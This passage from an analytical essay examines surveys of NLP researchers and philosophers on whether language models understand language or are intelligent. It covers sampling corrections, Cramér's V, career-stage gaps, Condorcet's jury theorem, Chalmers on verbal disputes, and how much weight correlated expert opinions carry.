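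The calculation uses the ACL's members as a stand-in for the survey's target population, although Americans may publish at the main NLP venues more often than their share of the membership suggests. It also assumes that respondents were typical of researchers in their region, which is doubtful for Asia and the Pacific, a region with only about 27 respondents but 26% of ACL members. The two sets of figures may also classify people differently. Respondents reported where they lived, while an early version of the paper describes the ACL's figures as members' countries of origin. A Chinese doctoral student in Seattle could therefore count as American in the survey and Chinese in the ACL's figures.

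Correcting for country leaves other imbalances. Michael and colleagues report that students made up 35% of respondents but 53% of ACL members. If students were more willing than professors to say that a text-only model could understand language, correcting for career stage as well would bring the figure back up. Gender needs little correction, since the sample had nearly the same proportions of men and women as the ACL's 2017 conference.

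Reweighting also makes the estimate slightly less precise, because it relies more heavily on the smaller group. The margin of error on the 45.5% is about six points, so the true figure could be from about 40% to 51% even if all the assumptions hold. The reweighted figure is no better evidence for a sceptical majority than the original was for an optimistic one. The calculation does show that the result can change by more than five points depending on who is counted as part of the field.

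### Field and the intelligence of current models

Two years later, Højer and colleagues asked about intelligence rather than understanding, and about existing systems rather than possible ones. They measured group differences with Cramér's V, which is 0 when every group gives the same mix of answers and 1 when the link between group and answer is as strong as it can be. The formula is

V = √(χ² / (*n*(*k* − 1)))

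where *n* is the number of respondents and *k* is the number of groups or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the actual counts are from those expected if all the groups answered alike. For two equally large groups and a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly overall, V is simply the gap between them. If 58% of one group and 42% of the other said yes, V would be 0.16.

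The associations were fairly weak for both field (V = 0.270) and career stage (V = 0.164). The table shows the fields that Højer and colleagues single out.

| Main field | Agreed that current systems are intelligent |
|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 60% |
| Cognitive science | About 45% |
| Computational social science | About 45% |
| "AI" | About 27% |
| Computational linguistics | About 14% |

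Respondents who named AI as their field were among the most sceptical about calling language models intelligent. Computational linguists were more sceptical still, perhaps because they know many sentences that language models misinterpret. Cognitive scientists were relatively open to the idea. Similarly, in the PhilPapers survey, philosophers of cognitive science were more likely than philosophers of mind to say that the Chinese room understands. Computer scientists were more willing than philosophers to attribute knowledge to language models.

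Some of these groups were tiny. Human-computer interaction was the only field with a majority for intelligence, but it had just eight respondents, so one or two different answers would have erased the majority. The reported 60% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of people out of eight. It could mean three out of five, but only if all three people who skipped the question in the entire survey came from this field. Otherwise, either the percentage or the count is slightly wrong.

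The survey offered 15 choices of field, so the average field had about 20 respondents. With 20 people, a figure of 45% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The result for computational linguists is more reliable because theirs was one of the four largest groups.

Having so many small groups also inflates V. If the team compared all 15 fields on all four answers, V would typically be about 0.2 in a sample of 300 even if the fields did not differ, because small groups differ by chance. The observed 0.270 is higher than chance would normally produce (*p* = 0.001), but the inflation makes the association look stronger than it is. For the same reason, the values for field and career stage are not directly comparable.

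#### People who want to build intelligent machines

Research goals also predicted opinions. About 16% of respondents said they aim to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely than others to call current systems intelligent (V = 0.208). The 22% whose goals included documenting or criticising technology's effects on society were more likely to strongly disagree that current systems are intelligent (V = 0.248).

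People choose what to work on partly because of what they believe. Someone who thinks that machine intelligence is impossible is unlikely to spend a career trying to create it. A difference of opinion between the people who build these systems and their critics therefore doesn't by itself show that the builders overrate them or that the critics underrate them.

The wording may also have created part of the link, because researchers' opinions could determine which goal they ticked. The full option was "creating technology that qualifies for my notion of 'intelligence'". Suppose two researchers do the same work on improving chatbots. One thinks chatbots are already intelligent, so she can tick this option. The other disagrees, so he ticks the option for practically useful technology. Their goals would then appear to explain their opinions, even though they do the same work.

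### The seniority gap

About 23% of senior researchers in the Højer survey said that current systems are intelligent, compared with about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students. These gaps are large for a V of only 0.164, probably because the survey included few postdocs and students. Only 29% of all respondents said that current systems are intelligent. If all the other respondents agreed at the same rate as senior researchers, postdocs and students together would have made up only about a fifth of the sample, or roughly 60 people. If each group had 30 people, either percentage could be off by about 18 points.

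The evidence for a link with career stage is also weaker than that for field. The *p*-value for career stage was 0.033, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing several group differences makes it more likely that one will appear by chance, and a standard correction for just these two comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.025.

Senior and junior researchers seemed to mean much the same thing by "intelligence". Højer and colleagues found that people at different career stages considered almost the same criteria relevant, except that postdocs rarely chose embodiment and students rarely chose interaction with an environment. Those exceptions might explain a little of the gap, since a chatbot has no body. Otherwise, the groups must have disagreed about how well current systems meet the criteria, or how well a system has to meet them. A professor and a student may both think intelligence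 involves reasoning, but the professor may want reasoning that almost never fails.

#### Present systems and future ones

Seniority seems to matter more for judgments of existing systems than for judgments of what machines could do. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between career stages when they asked about future systems based on similar technology. The 2022 NLP survey asked what a text-only model could do. A gap between senior and junior researchers as large as the one in the Højer survey would have been among its ten strongest correlations, but no such gap appeared there. Junior and senior consciousness researchers also gave similar answers in 2018 and 2019 when Francken and colleagues asked whether machines could be conscious.

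None of these results is strong on its own. The surveys covered different capacities and may have missed modest differences. Together, though, they are some evidence against the view that older researchers are more hostile to the idea of a machine with a mind.

#### Possible explanations

One explanation is that older researchers who have seen earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI come and go may be harder to impress than those who entered the field recently.

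Another is cohort, meaning the period in which people trained. Someone who finished a doctorate in 1995 may have learned to treat language processing as a matter of grammar and logic, while a student who started in 2023 has never worked in the field without ChatGPT. A cohort difference, unlike an effect of age, would persist as today's students grew older.

Familiarity with chatbots may also affect the answers, if students use them more than their supervisors do. Regular users see more of what a chatbot can do, while someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2022 may still judge it by its early mistakes.

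Professional interest could bias both senior researchers and students, so it does not show whose judgment is better. A professor who spent 20 years designing grammars for computers has a motive to doubt a technology that succeeded without them, while a student writing a thesis about language models has a motive to think well of them.

The similar answers about future systems count somewhat against professional investment as the main explanation. A researcher protecting older methods should be at least as reluctant to predict that later language models will succeed. Familiarity fits the pattern better because it concerns tools people already use. This is only a slight reason to prefer that explanation, and the survey did not ask how often respondents used chatbots.

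#### Why one survey cannot decide between them

A survey conducted once cannot separate age from cohort, because

age = year of survey − year of birth

Everyone in the Højer survey answered in the same year, so all the 60-year-olds were born in about 1964. Any difference between them and the 25-year-olds could come from their age or from the generation they belong to.

A single survey could at least measure the factors behind the other two explanations by asking how often people use chatbots and which methods they have published on. If senior and junior researchers who used chatbots equally often gave the same answers, familiarity would look like a good explanation. The survey still couldn't show whether using chatbots had changed anyone's mind.

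Surveying the same people again would help separate the effects of age and cohort. Suppose a team returned in 2044 to the students who called ChatGPT intelligent in 2024. If the students had become as sceptical as the professors of 2024, that would suggest an effect of age or experience. If they still called it intelligent, a cohort effect would look more likely. The team would need to ask about the ChatGPT of 2024, because otherwise the students' answers might change only because the machines had. Even then, 20 years of better machines could have changed what the students would call intelligent.

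## Does a split among experts show that the question is open?

People often treat the even split among NLP researchers as a reason to stay undecided about machine understanding. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Michael and colleagues put one question to a group of experts.
2. The experts are competent to answer it.
3. They reached their answers largely independently.
4. They divided about evenly.
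5. The question is therefore unresolved, and a non-expert should be undecided.

The premise that experts are evenly divided is the safest. Sampling error and the surplus of Americans in the sample could move the 51% by several points, but the argument only needs a large share of experts on each side. The claims that the experts answered a single question, were competent to answer it and reached their views independently are all doubtful, and together they don't support the conclusion.

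In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more reliable as the group grows, until it is almost certain to be right. His result assumes that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that their answers are independent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

Suppose each of the 327 NLP researchers had a 60% chance of being right. About 196 of them should then have given the right answer, and a split as close as 167 to 160 would occur less than once in a thousand polls. If it did occur, each vote in the lead would multiply the odds in favor of the majority's answer by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). A seven-vote lead would therefore move someone from even odds to about 17 to 1 that a text-only model could understand language. So a non-expert who accepted these premises should be confident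 rather than undecided, even though the opposite answer would have been favored if four people had changed their votes.

An even split is much less surprising if the researchers were answering different questions, if each was barely more likely to be right than by chance, or if many of them took their answers from the same few sources.

### One question or several

A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The philosopher William James replied that it depends on what "go round" means. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. People have nothing left to argue about once they see that "go round" can mean either of these things.

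Chalmers (2011) uses this story in *Verbal Disputes* to explain how people can seem to disagree about the world when they disagree only about a word. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if the two sides disagree about what some expression in the sentence means and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement.

To detect verbal disputes, Chalmers suggests barring the disputed word and its synonyms, then checking whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree, without the word "murderer", about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if the dispute is about whether Pluto is a planet, the two sides may find that they agree on everything about Pluto once they stop using the word "planet". The test can fail when a language has no other words for the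 point at issue, but Chalmers thinks this is rare.

Suppose two researchers, Maya and Tom, study the same text-only model. They agree that it summarises contracts accurately, explains puns and gives bad advice about tying knots. They agree about how it works inside and how it would do on any test either can think of. Maya says it understands language, and Tom says it doesn't. Tom has in mind an argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Harnad compared a system with only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word using only other Chinese words.

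If Maya and Tom can't use the words "understand", "comprehend" or "grasp", Maya can still say that the model uses words correctly in new situations, and Tom can still say that it has never seen or touched any of the things it writes about. Each agrees with the other's claim. They have nothing left to disagree about, so their dispute over whether the model understands was verbal. The NLP survey would have counted them as one vote on each side.

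Respondents can also give the same answer but mean different things by it, which Chalmers calls merely verbal agreement. Two respondents may both have agreed that a text-only model could understand language, one thinking of accurate summaries and the other of something close to a human mind.

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, it seems right to declare it over. No experiment could settle the dispute between Maya and Tom, because they already agree on what any experiment would find.

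Experts might still have good reasons to care about the word "understand." Chalmers notes that whether a community counts an act as "torture" can have serious consequences even when everyone agrees on what happened. Similarly, a hospital may trust a chatbot more if experts say it understands patients' questions. The NLP survey was also partly meant to measure disagreement about usage.

#### What is left without the word

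Chalmers stresses that a dispute can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another, and that many disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive. Some researchers would still disagree about language models even if they stopped using the word "understand".

Experts might disagree about whether a language model represents the world. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa's test of understanding is whether a system has a "world model", a stable but flexible framework that lets it reason in unfamiliar conditions. One researcher may expect a text-only model to develop such a framework, while another expects it to learn correlations that will fail in new situations. Experiments can help settle this disagreement because it is about what is inside the model and what the model will do.

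People understand a situation partly by knowing what causes what, which lets them work out what would happen if something changed. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether language models also form concepts based on cause and effect, or achieve the same results through correlations alone.

Experts may also disagree because they hold different views on consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) argues that every discussion of whether language models understand depends in part on whether understanding requires consciousness. That goes too far, since people can argue about world models without any view on consciousness. Disagreement over whether understanding requires consciousness can also be purely about the word "understand". If two people agree that a chatbot has no experiences and differ only on whether it can "understand" without them, they have nothing left to dispute once they stop using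 the word. They would still disagree if one of them thought the chatbot had experiences and the other didn't.

The NLP survey contains some evidence that the split was not wholly verbal. The two sides also tended to disagree about statements on scaling and linguistic structure that don't contain the word "understand". But those correlations were only moderate, so many pairs of respondents could still, like Maya and Tom, have disagreed only about the word.

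A clear definition of understanding would let researchers test more of the dispute. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes one based on whether a system gives satisfactory answers to questions within a chosen subject. There are usually too many questions to ask them all, so testers would ask a sample and request explanations. A good explanation indicates how the system would answer many similar questions, much as a pupil who explains how to carry digits shows how she would do thousands of other sums. Maya could accept this definition, but Tom would say it leaves out what he meant by understanding.

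Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding. Human understanding relies on knowledge of causes and needs little data, so it suits problems with few records. A language model may have a new kind, based on statistical patterns, that suits problems with an enormous amount of recorded knowledge. If so, a plain yes or no to "Does it understand?" may mislead, because a model could have one kind of understanding and lack another.

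Both halves of the field could then be right about different kinds of understanding. But the 2022 statement required understanding only in *some* non-trivial sense, so anyone who considers the statistical kind non-trivial should have agreed with it.

*Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* questions whether there is a hidden fact about understanding to discover. It treats "understanding" as something people attribute to one another because it helps them predict behaviour, and asks when it is reasonable to attribute it to a language model. Condorcet's result assumes that the question has a correct answer, but on this view experts could be right or wrong only about how useful the attribution is, not about whether the model "really" understands.

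### Who the relevant experts are

Judging whether a model understands language requires knowing both what understanding involves and what the model can do. Philosophers specialise in the first and NLP researchers in the second. Cognitive scientists study how people understand language, which is the one case everybody accepts. No single group has all the relevant expertise, and the groups tend to give different answers, so a survey's result depends partly on which experts it includes. Computer scientists, for example, were three times as likely as philosophers to say that language models know things.

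People also need feedback to become reliable judges. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, but an NLP researcher who says that a model understands never finds out. Most of the NLP researchers surveyed doubted that text-only benchmarks, the field's usual tests, could measure understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer warn that psychologists' tests rely on assumptions about how people think that may not hold for language models. A person who passes a reasoning test has probably reasoned, because nobody can memorise patterns from trillions of words.

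#### Whether training protects philosophers' judgments

Philosophers often argue from their judgments about imaginary cases such as the Chinese room. Experiments since the early 2000s have found that irrelevant details, such as the order in which people read two cases, affect ordinary people's judgments. Some philosophers reply with the "expertise defence", the claim that training makes their judgments more reliable. Rini explains the analogy behind it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. Untrained people make mistakes about physics, but nobody takes this as a reason to distrust physicists. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral Intuitions* that the defence works only if philosophers' judgments are both different from other people's and better.

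Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Some participants read a version that described the same programmes by how many people would die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although both versions describe the same outcomes.

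The wording influenced philosophers as much as it did the other academics. Making people wait 15 seconds and encouraging them to consider other wordings didn't reduce its influence. Philosophers who said they were experts on this effect were just as susceptible.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reached a slightly more favourable conclusion. In one of their five cases, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that would send it towards a fisherman. Laypeople's judgments, but not moral philosophers', differed significantly depending on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. In a problem like the one about the disease, however, the wording affected both groups. Across all five cases, the effect was smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. Wiegmann acknowledged in a comment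 that the shark result would not be significant after a correction for testing several effects.

Other evidence suggests that philosophers reason well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did. Training may therefore improve reasoning more than it stabilises immediate reactions to a case. If so, a philosopher's argument about the Chinese room deserves more weight than the fact that 67% of philosophers said the room doesn't understand. This is an extrapolation, because the framing experiments used moral dilemmas rather than cases about machines.

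### How many independent opinions there are

The NLP researchers filled in the survey privately, so they did not directly influence one another's answers, but that does not make their judgments independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who share evidence, concepts and methods tend to be right or wrong together, even if they never speak. In 2022 many NLP researchers had read the same papers, tried the same few models and watched the same arguments on Twitter. A test that misled one of them about a model probably misled others in the same way.

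Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In a simple version, *n* people are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is *r*. Together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. For 327 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is

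327 / (1 + 326 × 0.1) ≈ 9.7

so the 327 answers would carry the weight of about ten independent ones.

| Average correlation between errors | Independent opinions that 327 answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 327 |
| 0.01 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure how strongly the researchers' errors are correlated without knowing the right answers. But even a weak correlation matters a great deal in a large group, and adding people hardly helps. At 0.1, answers from all 6,323 members of the target population would still be worth only about as much as ten independent ones. The correlation makes the answers weaker evidence about machines, but it doesn't make them a less precise measure of opinion in the field.

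A view is no less trustworthy just because the experts who hold it rely on the same evidence. Chemists, for example, agree that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen largely because they rely on the same experiments. Those experiments support the view, and the number of chemists who hold it adds little. Likewise, a non-expert would learn more about whether machines understand from the best argument on each side than from another thousand survey responses.

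Michael and colleagues think loyalty to a camp may have affected some answers, which would make them even less independent. In the extreme case, half the respondents would repeat Bender and Koller's argument and half would repeat the argument that good prediction requires understanding, so the poll would contain only two independent opinions, however many people took part. The real respondents were not that uniform, since their views on other issues did not divide neatly into two camps.

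### What the split does support

A more modest argument is that if many well-informed people have considered the arguments and still disagree, neither answer is obvious. This doesn't require their opinions to be independent. Schwitzgebel makes this argument about machine experience in *AI and Consciousness*. In 2017 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious, while other leading researchers think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Either side could be wrong, but neither is likely to have missed a simple point that would settle the matter.

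Schwitzgebel says he assumes the dispute is about more than how to use the word "consciousness". The same assumption is riskier for "understanding", because people like Maya and Tom can disagree even when neither has missed anything.

Someone who knows only that the experts are split has good reason to be undecided about whether language models understand, but a different question is often more useful to her. If she wants a chatbot to translate her lease, for example, she needs to know how often it mistranslates leases, which testers can measure without deciding whether it understands them.

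Michael and colleagues claim much less for their poll than the argument requires. They call the results "descriptive, not prescriptive" and say that a majority vote cannot resolve the issues. The polls do show which premises a writer cannot take for granted with a particular audience. If NLP researchers still think as the respondents did in 2022, about half of them will not accept a paper's assumption that text-only models could understand language, and about half will not accept the opposite assumption. Nearly two thirds will not accept text-only benchmark scores as a measure of understanding.

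The best figures for philosophers are from 2020. About two thirds of those surveyed agreed that the Chinese room understands nothing, so a writer who assumes this can expect most philosophers to accept it. Only 27% agreed that no future AI will be conscious, and 39% disagreed, so a writer who makes that claim will need to argue for it.
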